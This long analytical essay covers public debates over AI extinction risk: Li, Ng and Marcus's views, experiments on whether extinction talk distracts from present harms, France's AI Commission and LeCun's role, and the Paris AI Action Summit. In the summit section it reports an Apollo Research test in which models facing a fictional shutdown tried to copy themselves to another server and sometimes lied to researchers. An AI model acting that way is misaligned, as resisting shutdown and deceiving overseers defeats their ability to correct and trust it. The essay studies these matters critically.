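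Li's position on weapons has shifted. In 2018 she called weaponised AI contrary to her principles. Gioino reported that in a podcast clip published in November 2026, she said war has always used the latest tools. That doesn't mean she approves of armies using AI, but the shift is notable for someone who puts present harms first, because military AI can already kill people.

### Ng, Marcus and the missing scenario

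Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus both complain that nobody has properly explained how AI would kill everyone. Ng considers the scenarios too vague to assess.

Vagueness is a problem for officials, who cannot write a safety test for "AI takes over somehow", but it is not evidence that the risk is small. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, so a vague danger can be more probable than a detailed one. Two months after Ng dismissed the scenarios as vague, he gave senators his estimate of the risk, one in 10 million. If he could not assess the scenarios, he had no basis for so small and precise a number.

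Legislators have also found parts of the danger specific enough to write down. Constantin points to a recital, an explanatory paragraph, in the European Union's AI Act. It lists AI models that copy themselves and problems in controlling models whose behaviour departs from human intent. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself even if they don't know what would happen afterwards.

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI companies, has held a similar opinion since 2023. He told Agence France-Presse that year that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete" (CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023)). But he described a possible catastrophe in which someone uses AI to manipulate markets and cause mayhem, and Americans wrongly blame Russia and escalate, perhaps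 to nuclear war (Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

He returned to the subject after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that this belief was sincere and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Fear of extinction surged within a week, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*.

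In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks, accepts that some companies really hold these fears, and accuses the companies of hubris. But he does not think that machines are trying to take over or will be soon, or that they are superintelligent yet, although he presumes they will be. Even if both were true and nobody could unplug the machines, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last human. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He also thinks that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about war.

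Marcus is right that killing everyone is far harder than killing very many people, and those who warn of extinction often overlook the difference. His demand for a detailed plan is less persuasive, because a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to name the moves. But that comparison only works if the machine is both far more capable than us and opposed to us, and Marcus denies that either is true today. His argument is therefore strong for 2030, the year in his headline, but much weaker for later decades.

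On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump, Marcus said that self-regulation by the companies was "not enough" (PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026)).

### The distraction argument

Li and Marcus both think that talk of extinction does harm in itself. The editors of the journal Nature made the same complaint in June 2023. In a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument has three steps:

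1. Talk of extinction takes up the attention of the public, journalists and officials.
2. Without it, that attention would go to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve the attention more.

The argument depends heavily on its last step. If attention is scarce, talk of deepfakes also takes attention from extinction, so scarcity alone is not a reason to put either first. Li and Ng must also claim that extinction is very unlikely, or that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could accept the first two steps and conclude that governments should spend less time on deepfakes.

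Critics often say that talk of extinction has driven up hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted interest and money to AI, and that the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. Marcus writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts the end of humanity, but the two may go together because both follow advances in AI. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract somewhat from current harms if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down those harms.

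### What Hoes and Gilardi found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts the public. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

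The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

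The headlines about existential risk raised concern about it, increasing AI's perceived capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument holds for individuals, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on that concern. The *p*-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

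| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Capability (1–10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Study 3 did not repeat this result. Its unadjusted figures have a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a small fall is possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely. Study 3 was also larger, and its participants rated every statement in a category instead of one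 chosen at random.

In Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk roughly equally. Equal ratings are strange if one of the risks is human extinction, which suggests that a ten-point scale captures such differences poorly.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or fraud. Some readers go further, and the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes encouraged that reading when she posted on social media that existential risks do not distract from immediate harms. She was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does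 not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The more careful version is right because participants saw five headlines once, and the group that saw none had still lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they could rate both a ten. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, which require a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

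### Officials have less attention to spare

A newspaper reader can easily worry about both extinction and present harms, but a minister has a fixed number of staff, a legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a summit lasts two days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accordingly treats the argument that extinction risk distracts from present harms as weakened for individuals but open for institutions, where agendas, funding and regulators' attention are at stake. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

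The European AI Act is evidence that lawmakers can deal with both present harms and extinction risk. The recital that mentions loss of control also lists disinformation and major accidents in critical sectors, as Constantin notes. But adding a risk to a list takes little effort, and the officials who enforce the law will still have to decide which cases to open. To find out whether concern about extinction has crowded out other work, researchers would need to compare particular ministries and regulators before and after 2023, looking at how many people they assigned to discrimination or fraud, how much they spent and whom they invited to testify.

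Even if attention to extinction crowds out present harms, dropping it from the agenda would not necessarily help Li's causes, because officials might spend the time on something else. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation of AI. He did not make an exception for the guardrails that Li wants. When PBS played her the clip three months later, she replied that AI still needs guardrails by the time it reaches the public.

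## What did France's AI commission say about extinction risk, and what was LeCun's part?

The French government set up its AI Commission on 19 September 2023, between the extinction statement of May and the Bletchley summit of November. Its members had about six months to recommend what the state should do about AI. *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), their report, has a few paragraphs on extinction risk. The commission wrote that today's AI would not end humanity and that existential threats from later systems were hypothetical, but it also wanted the state to be able to test the most advanced models.

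LeCun was one of the commission's fifteen members. Several passages in the report resemble his public statements, but the members published it collectively and attributed no part of it to any individual.

### Who sat on the Commission

The government asked the commission's members to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". They wrote mainly about investment, computing power and training, as almost any group with that task would. Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, co-chaired the commission with Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris and later became the President's envoy for the AI Action Summit.

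The other members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; and Luc Julia of Renault, a co-creator of Apple's assistant Siri. Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, and Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher at Inria, the national computer science institute, also had seats, as did a law professor and a trade unionist. In a later talk, *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, Varoquaux (2024) counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society on the Commission.

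Fifteen rapporteurs worked with the members, and the whole group met about once a week, for 23 plenary sessions in all. The Commission lists 600 hearings in its key figures but elsewhere refers to hearings with 600 people, which may not mean the same thing. About 7,000 members of the public contributed through Agora, a consultation app. The co-chairs' group handed the report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre.

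The members gave the text their "general approval" and described it as a "majority consensus", so a member could dislike a sentence and still approve the whole. LeCun's name on the list is weak evidence that he agreed with any particular passage, and no evidence that he wrote it.

### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

In Section 1.2 of the report, which has this question as its title, the Commission answers, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." It then states that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity. Few of the people who had warned of extinction would have disagreed, because Bengio and Hinton were worried about later systems, not the chatbots of March 2024. Yet in the executive summary, the Commission contrasts the same sentence with "the horror scenarios put forward by some", as if those people had been talking about current products.

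The Commission also got the warning itself wrong. It says that in spring 2023, 60 experts and celebrities called for making the prevention of human extinction by out-of-control AI a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict. That is roughly the Center for AI Safety's May statement, but the footnote cites the pause letter, which does not mention extinction and had far more signatories. The Commission added the words "out-of-control" itself, since the May statement does not say how AI might cause extinction.

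The footnote may just be careless, but a reader who follows it will not find the May statement or its signatories, who included Joseph Sifakis in Grenoble. The Commission had two documents to answer and did not engage with the arguments in either. It remarked that "the extinction of mankind is no mean feat!" and turned to public opinion.

Here it cites an Ipsos survey from May and June 2023 in which 68 percent of French respondents thought AI development should pause, as did 79 percent of Chinese and 74 percent of American respondents. The members compare these fears with early fears of the railway. They write that the idea that speed would blind passengers was baseless, but that trains did cause serious accidents and the authorities had to respond. The comparison is fairer than it first looks, because the members grant that some of the fears were justified. But it has the same weakness as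 LeCun's jet engine comparison, because people can write better rules after a railway accident but not after extinction.

The members then sorted the risks into imperfections, malicious use and systemic risks. Imperfections include biased decisions and invented facts, such as the fictitious court cases that ChatGPT supplied to an American lawyer. Malicious use covers cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and weapons. On weapons, the members wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. Their evidence was a 2024 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which covered only biological attacks. The study tested models available at the time, so it is also weak evidence about later ones.

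The list of systemic risks includes "critical emergent behavior", which the members do not explain in this section. Researchers usually call an ability or tendency "emergent" if nobody designed it and it appeared as the model grew, so this entry is the closest to loss of control.

The members discuss a threat to humanity as a whole only at the end of the section. They write that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in every task, let alone threaten humanity's existence. They call such prospects "still hypothetical and may never materialize", and say they should not be the "alpha and omega" of France's approach. But they call for vigilance, and therefore consider it "essential" that France be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, so that it can spot new risks early.

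This is a reasonable position for someone who considers extinction unlikely or distant, and it is much milder than LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous". But the members give no estimate of the risk and no reason to think it may never materialise.

### Machines that surpass people

The members had a second opportunity in section 1.12, "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" They answered yes. They expected machines to overtake humans in "many, many areas", gradually and at a pace nobody could predict. They also expected models to learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world. The forecast about mathematics has held up well, given the proofs of 2026. The members thought people would probably have AI assistants for every task at work and at home by the end of the decade.

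The commission's members expected robots to take longer. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that what people find easy is often hardest for a machine, and the members gave the repeated delays to self-driving cars as an example.

The section closes by describing a good future and a bad one. In the bad one, information bubbles weaken democracy, many workers cannot keep up with the machines, and a few companies or countries own the best technology and take most of the profit. These harms are serious, but in each of them people still control the machines.

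The Commission predicted that machines would outdo people in more and more areas, but did not ask whether people would still be able to correct them or switch them off. This is a more serious flaw than the mistaken footnote. Bengio starts from the same prediction, and he and LeCun disagree about what happens next. LeCun's answer is to build machines with fixed objectives and guardrails. The Commission had only its expectation that progress would be gradual, which would give people more time, but it did not say what they should do with that time.

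### How much money for vigilance?

The Commission put a price on nearly all of its 25 recommendations, so readers can compare what it called essential with what it proposed to spend. The plan would cost about €27 billion over five years.

| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European chip industry for AI | €7.7 billion |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | €5.5 billion |
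| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | €3.6 billion |
| Global governance of AI | €300 million |
| Public and private capacity to evaluate AI systems | €15 million |
| Public debate and awareness | €10 million |

Evaluation receives about 0.06 percent of the total, or €3 million a year. Testing is much cheaper than making chips, so a small share does not prove neglect. But €3 million would employ about 30 specialists at €100,000 each, with nothing left for the computers they need, and the money was meant to equip both France and Europe. Evaluation is also not among the seven recommendations that SCAI lists as priorities, although global governance is.

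The purpose of the testing also changes during the report. In section 1.2, the members want to examine the most advanced systems for new risks. Section 2.3.2, which sets out the plan, is mostly about whether products comply with European law. Its examples are medical devices and recruitment software, and the failures it describes are false answers, discrimination, leaked data and illegal content. The members call red teaming, in which independent testers attack a system to find its faults, "very promising", but admit that nobody agrees on how to do it thoroughly. They do not propose testing whether a model can copy itself, deceive its testers or resist shutdown.

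They also opposed putting a single French "AI Safety Office" in charge of applying the whole European law, arguing that this would make the system less resilient and keep the existing regulators from learning about AI. They preferred to have each regulator supervise AI in its own field, such as a health regulator for AI in health, with shared technical support.

That is a sound argument for most products, because a health regulator understands the harm a bad diagnosis can do. It works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone break into a hospital, a bank and a power station, since none of their regulators would have a particular duty to test the model itself. In January 2024, the think tank Institut Montaigne had argued for the opposite arrangement. Its report *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for a national authority whose main task would be to evaluate the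 performance and risks of the most advanced AI, starting with an evaluation centre that same year. Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the think tank considered France late.

In early 2025 the government settled on something in between. It created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating and securing AI, which brings together the cybersecurity agency, Inria, the national testing laboratory and a centre of digital expertise. Campus France notes that the government did this without creating a new legal structure. The result is close to the shared support the Commission had wanted, but the Institut Montaigne and the foreign institutes that France had to deal with may also have contributed to it.

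### A World AI Organization

The Commission was much bolder on international rules. It counted at least fifty international AI initiatives, most with French participation, and complained that none was binding and none had enough money or legitimacy. It recommended that France use the summit it was about to host to found a World AI Organization by treaty.

The new body would set binding standards for AI systems, including audit standards. It would also assess the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and choose priorities for public-interest projects. Half of its representatives would come from states and intergovernmental organisations, and the other half would be individuals from four groups: researchers, private bodies that serve the general interest, companies, and local territories. If the four groups were equal in size, companies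 would hold an eighth of the seats. Because companies would help govern an organisation that regulates them, the Commission suggested giving the audit standards to a separate, largely autonomous body.

A fund with about €500 million a year would pay for free AI services and independent research. Companies and others that invest heavily in computing power would offer 1 percent of it to developing countries.

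These are stronger powers than anything governments agreed at Bletchley. Someone who fears extinction could welcome binding standards and compulsory audits, which the signatories of the pause letter had also wanted in some form. So scepticism about extinction does not have to lead to weak regulation. The members wrote that common safety rules would protect users and create the trust that AI businesses need, but they did not design the organisation with loss of control in mind. They also did not mention in this section of their report that Bengio was already chairing a review of the evidence much like the one they proposed.

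The Commission based France's claim to host the organisation partly on a contrast with Britain. At the November summit, it wrote, "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed, whereas France had recognised the risks and also emphasised the benefits. This overstates what happened, at least in the text that governments agreed, which referred to catastrophic harm. The members thought the French position could bring countries together, and that France could be a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. A moderate position on extinction risk was therefore diplomatically useful to France, which would have had this reason to hold it whatever LeCun thought.

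### Which passages could be LeCun's?

The table compares passages in the report with LeCun's public views and notes where else each idea could have come from.

| What the Commission wrote | LeCun's public view | Other possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI will not end humanity | Agrees, and extends this to future AI | Nearly everyone, including many who warn |
| Machines will surpass people gradually | Agrees | A common opinion among economists and engineers |
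| Physical tasks that people find easy are hard for machines | Agrees, and often mentions a child clearing the table | The Commission credits Moravec |
| Defenders who adopt AI can keep up with cybercriminals | Agrees, and expects the "Good Guys' AI police" to win | A standard view in cybersecurity |
| Open AI systems help to make AI safer | Agrees, and thinks AI platforms must be open | Mensch and Varoquaux both work on open models or software |
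| Progress will probably combine machine learning with the older approach of explicit rules | Puts his hopes in machines that learn their own model of the world | Closer to what Gary Marcus has long recommended |
| An international body should set binding standards | Relies mainly on engineers to make AI safe | Earlier proposals modelled on climate and energy bodies |

The matches with LeCun's views are real, but section 1 of the Commission's report would look much the same if its members had only read the newspapers and talked to French technology companies. Sections 1.2 and 1.12, where LeCun's distinctive arguments would be most relevant, don't mention world models, objective-driven AI or his claim that only evolved creatures want to dominate. The members even left open whether the next advance would extend generative AI or replace it, although LeCun had taken a position on that question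 three months before they started work.

LeCun's employer, Meta, does not seem to have got its way on everything. The Commission named Meta among the giants that dominate most of the digital economy, and asked for tougher competition policy to prevent similar dominance in AI. But the Commission's support for open systems suited Meta very well.

No minutes, drafts or voting records from the commission are public, and Varoquaux names LeCun only in the list of members. It is therefore impossible to tell whether LeCun argued for the sentence about horror scenarios, softened it, or was absent when it was discussed. Another member could have supplied it, such as Luc Julia, who had published a book in 2019 called *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist").

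The Commission would probably have treated extinction as a side issue even without LeCun. The government had asked how France could catch up, and the members had several reasons to take that view before any of them consulted a Turing Award winner. He may still have made the others more comfortable with that choice. But the Commission did not openly use his standing in its discussion of fear and extinction, even though it could have cited him in response to the signatures of his fellow prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio. The government's appointment of a sceptic is well documented, but his influence on the Commission's position is conjecture.

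### The critics

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, objected that the Commission had no specialist in AI safety, that its members had conflicts of interest, and that it had not answered the scientists' warnings.

The first objection is largely right. A chart in the Commission's report divides the group's expertise into five areas: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. Safety is not among them. LeCun's work on objective-driven AI makes him a partial exception, but he was also the member least likely to think the problem urgent. The Commission may have heard from safety researchers among the 600 experts and stakeholders it consulted, but it did not say which of them changed its views.

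France had few such specialists. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a young Paris organisation that works to reduce AI risks through education, says its courses at the École normale supérieure and on a well-known master's programme are the first and only accredited AI safety courses in the country. But the Commission needed only one or two specialists, and the government could have asked Sifakis.

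Eight of the commission's fifteen members were technology executives, a majority in a body that decided by majority consensus. They had an obvious interest in public money for AI. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the spending plans closely, but it does not show that the members were wrong about extinction, and executives of AI companies had also signed the May statement.

The strongest complaint is that the Commission left warnings unanswered, since its footnote was mistaken and it said nothing about control. Its members could reply that they had promised a five-year plan for France, not a treatise on superintelligence, and that they did call for vigilance. That defence would be stronger if they had allotted more than €15 million to vigilance.

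CeSIA also objects more broadly to the race for AI, and it has used opinion polls to make its case. Its *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* presents a survey by the polling firm OpinionWay in which 8 percent of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42 percent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62 percent chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21 percent chose performance and innovation. CeSIA commissioned the survey and has an interest in the result. The question also differs from the one behind the Commission's 68 percent, so the two figures do not show that support for a pause has fallen.

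The two polls show that the Commission proposed a race that much of the public did not want, though they are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The Commission knew of this opposition and responded with a plan for public debates, "AI cafés" and training, assuming that people who understood AI better would accept it more readily. Some would, but Hinton and Bengio understood AI very well and still warned about its dangers.

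### The findings in Shanghai

In July 2024 Varoquaux presented the Commission's analysis at an event on international AI governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. His slides are the fullest account by a member of what the Commission wanted foreigners to hear, although he may have said things that aren't on them.

He described AI as neither good nor bad in itself, and as a gradual evolution in technology that would revolutionise everyday life only over the long term. He noted that earlier inventions such as electricity and cars had brought progress and new dangers, "some fantasized". He gave examples of medical benefits, including software that reads mammograms, and said there was a bubble in AI investment.

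Varoquaux's table of risks follows the Commission's three groups and ends with "critical emergent behavior." He then devoted slides to misinformation, privacy, discrimination, the growing use of computing power and the concentration of power, but none to that last entry. On discrimination, he cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a biased system helped officials accuse innocent families of fraud. On computing power, he showed that training the largest models now took more computation than the biggest supercomputer could do in a day. These problems are well documented, and several bear on his own research. He did not mention extinction in the slides, even to reject it.

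Varoquaux's Shanghai slides also described a weaker World AI Organization than the report did. In the report it would set "binding" standards and "decide" on strategic priorities, whereas in the slides it would establish standards and "advise" on priorities. Varoquaux compared shared governance of AI with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses. He may have meant nothing by the change, since a slide has little room. But an audience in Shanghai that had only the slides to go on would have seen a French proposal for cooperation on standards and open technology, with the possibility of losing control of AI mentioned in three words at the bottom of a table.

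## How did the hosts of the Paris summit present AI risk?

The hosts of the AI Action Summit talked about AI's risks mostly in terms of jobs, energy use and countries that might miss out on the technology. They described the fear of losing control of AI as a mood of 2023 that had passed. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the summit, did most of the talking. In early 2024, while she was finishing the AI Commission's report, President Macron's office had asked her to be his envoy.

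### "Safety" leaves the name

In July 2024, Bouverot was in Washington to discuss the summit with American officials. The host of the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) asked her why France had renamed the Safety Summit the Action Summit. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot". She also thought companies had made enough voluntary promises at the first two summits, and she wanted concrete results.

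Her main project was "public interest AI", which meant helping countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia get computing power, data and training. She doubted that a summit about red teaming or the most advanced models would mean much to citizens around the world. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change.

Bouverot wanted the national AI safety institutes to continue testing, and she thought most results should be public, apart from those that concern national security. But she thought the danger arose from particular uses of AI. Speaking on the day of the CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disrupted airlines, she remarked that losing access to a chatbot is annoying but does not delay anyone's flight. She said an airline that used AI in its operations should follow special procedures, as airlines already do for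 other inventions. The AI Commission had used much the same reasoning to favor a separate regulator for each field, and her approach has the same gap for general-purpose models.

That same month, seven months before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks Britain had emphasised at Bletchley, which were misuse and loss of control of the most advanced systems. In Carnegie's view, France was doing so to promote its own idea of AI governance.

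Alondra Nelson, an American social scientist who sat on the summit's steering committee, lists the final programme's five themes in *Three Fallacies* (2025): AI that serves the public; jobs; culture and innovation; trust and openness; and worldwide governance. Safety was now one subject among several, and because the sessions ran in parallel, nobody could attend them all.

### "No evidence of that risk today"

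France left the possibility of AI escaping human control off the summit's agenda, though Britain had included it at Bletchley. When an interviewer raised this in early February 2025, Bouverot answered, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She remembered Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment" at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT. She said the world had since turned to the technology's tangible effects, and that France had not caused that change. She wanted the summit to work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

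If Bouverot meant that no AI system had escaped or come close to it, she was right. But researchers had found some evidence pointing to the risk. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave several leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. The models tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked why. The experiment shows that models could form such a plan, but the attempts failed and the scenario was artificial, so it doesn't show that they could carry it out.

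Bengio overstated the case in the other direction when he spoke of "very strong, clear, and simple evidence" that people were building systems with their own goals. Tests of this kind can't establish that much. Early evidence from artificial tests is still a good reason to put a subject on an agenda, particularly at a meeting held to decide what governments should look into.

Stuart Russell suspected that France had another motive for downgrading safety, which was to signal that it would not over-regulate companies that came to do business there. Bouverot defended the summit by saying that a summit has limits. "We don't want to solve everything, we can't, nobody can," she said.

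### Two days of science

The summit week began with a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, the first event on the official calendar in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The scientists who spoke there therefore had a platform that the state had endorsed. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools, hosted the conference. Its *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) puts attendance at more than 3,800. Bouverot opened the conference, and three ministers attended. The 94 speakers included LeCun, Philippe Aghion and Joëlle Barral, who had all served with Bouverot on the AI Commission.

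Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley and Inria, chaired the conference with Eric Moulines of the École Polytechnique. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* describes Jordan's opening speech, in which he attacked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk by name. He said they wanted to take all of humanity's knowledge for free, spend billions or trillions of dollars turning it into a superintelligent machine, and save humanity with it. He called the plan "nonsense" and the "Silicon Valley Fever Dream", and said the race to build the biggest language model was "not feasible and is going to ruin us".

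Jordan wants to combine machine learning with economics to build systems that help many people and firms trade and share information. He thinks regulators should look at equilibria, the patterns into which such a market settles, instead of the underlying algorithms. This approach suits a marketplace or a music service well, but it is less useful if the danger comes from one very capable system, because it may be too late to intervene by the time a regulator can observe the equilibrium.

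In that speech, Jordan was criticizing the promise of superintelligence, not the warnings about it. The two are connected, since superintelligence can't kill anyone if nobody can build it. But someone who agreed with him that the race would "ruin us" could just as well conclude that governments should stop it, which is close to what the signatories of the pause letter wanted.

LeCun spoke late on the first day, then joined Jordan and two other scientists for a fireside chat. He told the audience, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" He also advised them to abandon generative models and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). The industry did not follow his advice, and HEC Paris notes that two of the most advanced systems at the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, relied on reinforcement learning.

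LeCun argued for openness, fearing that rivalry between states would tempt governments to outlaw the release of open-source models. He said that secrecy "would be a huge mistake" and that a few companies in China or on the American West Coast should not control culture and knowledge. Neither HEC Paris nor the institute reports any remark of his about extinction. He gave the hosts a reason to think that human-level AI was not close, and an argument for the open models that French companies such as Mistral were building.

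The programme in the Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society* lists a plenary slot for Bengio the next afternoon. An attendee, in a report republished by the Chinese site NetEase, singled out Bengio and LeCun as the conference's two guiding voices, LeCun for his vision beyond today's language models and Bengio for a balanced plan that put safety first. The report is weak evidence, but the hosts plainly let Bengio make his case at the same conference as LeCun.

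The institute's account of the two-day meeting quotes Jordan and LeCun but does not mention Bengio, who also spoke there. It quotes the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen, who wanted to "go beyond mere AI safety", and reports a consensus that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "may never come to fruition in its classical definition". Bengio could have accepted "may never" as a bare possibility, but it is a strange summary of a meeting that included him, because in the same period he was telling another Paris audience that humanity might be gone in ten years.

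People who worked on AI safety held a separate conference on the same two days as the summit. According to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brought officials, economists and technologists together in Paris. They included the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, who disputed that market forces alone would be enough to control AI.

### Li's article and keynote

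On 7 February the Financial Times published Fei-Fei Li's article *Now more than ever, AI needs a governance framework*. The next day TechCrunch reported on it under a headline containing the phrase it became known for, "science, not science fiction". Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Regulation, Policy, Governance* lists both pieces with their dates.

Li proposed three principles for AI policy. She explained them again after the summit in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025):

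1. Policy should rest on science, not science fiction. To respect the science, governments first have to understand the facts, so officials need to educate themselves.
2. Policy should be pragmatic. Li thinks that governments can slip into ideology, and she wants guardrails that still protect innovation.
3. Policy should support the whole ecosystem, in which she includes energy, universities, the public sector and private companies.

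According to the newsletter The Current, Li suggested that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, could supply accurate information about AI's effects in the real world. She expected AI to bring good medical care to more people but also to worsen existing biases, and she wanted rules that reduced the harm and rewarded companies for using AI responsibly. She had proposed the same programme to American senators in 2023. In the article, "science, not science fiction" was part of a case for governing AI.

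On 10 February Li gave the opening keynote at the Grand Palais, where the summit took place. According to quotations in a summary by the consultancy PrivacyUX, she began with the evolution of sight, then discussed deep learning, her own bet on large datasets, and the video games whose players had helped pay for faster chips. She said AI was now "going from an observer to an actor". She hoped it would protect people's dignity, especially the most vulnerable people's, and dared her audience to build "a human centered AI". Bengio worries about the same change from observing to acting, because a system that acts can do harm that a system that only answers questions cannot.

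At the same opening, Bouverot said it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She also asked participants to focus on uses that serve the public and to make AI fit with the ecological transition.

Li called the keynote an honour but did not say who had invited her. Bouverot most likely did, since she ran the preparations. If so, Li's opinion of extinction risk may not have been the reason. Li was the most famous woman in the field, and in the Washington podcast Bouverot had asked for the names of "great women in AI" to invite and said she wanted the photographs from Paris to show more women than those from other AI events.

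The hosts treated Li well. Macron invited her to dinner, and she met separately with ministers from several countries, including France. On the evening before the summit, Bouverot spoke at a reception that the insurer AXA, a supporter of Li's institute, helped host.

Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Li's institute, echoed her phrase when he told Stanford HAI that worries about conscious AI were "science fiction rather than science". But he called the dismissal of safety at the summit "a dangerous myopia" and wanted governments to pursue both safety and innovation.

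### What the President said

Macron closed the first day with a speech that contained neither "science fiction" nor the word "risk". The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), is mostly about money. He announced €109 billion of private investment, much of it for data centres, which is about four times the cost of the AI Commission's plan. He offered investors 35 sites and plenty of nuclear electricity. He told them that a good friend across the ocean says "drill, baby, drill", but that in France they can just "plug, baby, plug". He promised to speed up permits by copying the approach used to rebuild Notre-Dame, with a clear deadline and one person in charge.

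Macron said in the speech that France would keep defending copyright, human creativity and children, and that AI would be an assistant that did not make people give up the world they believe in. He left regulation for the next day's meeting with other leaders. He did not mention extinction risk, even to argue against it.

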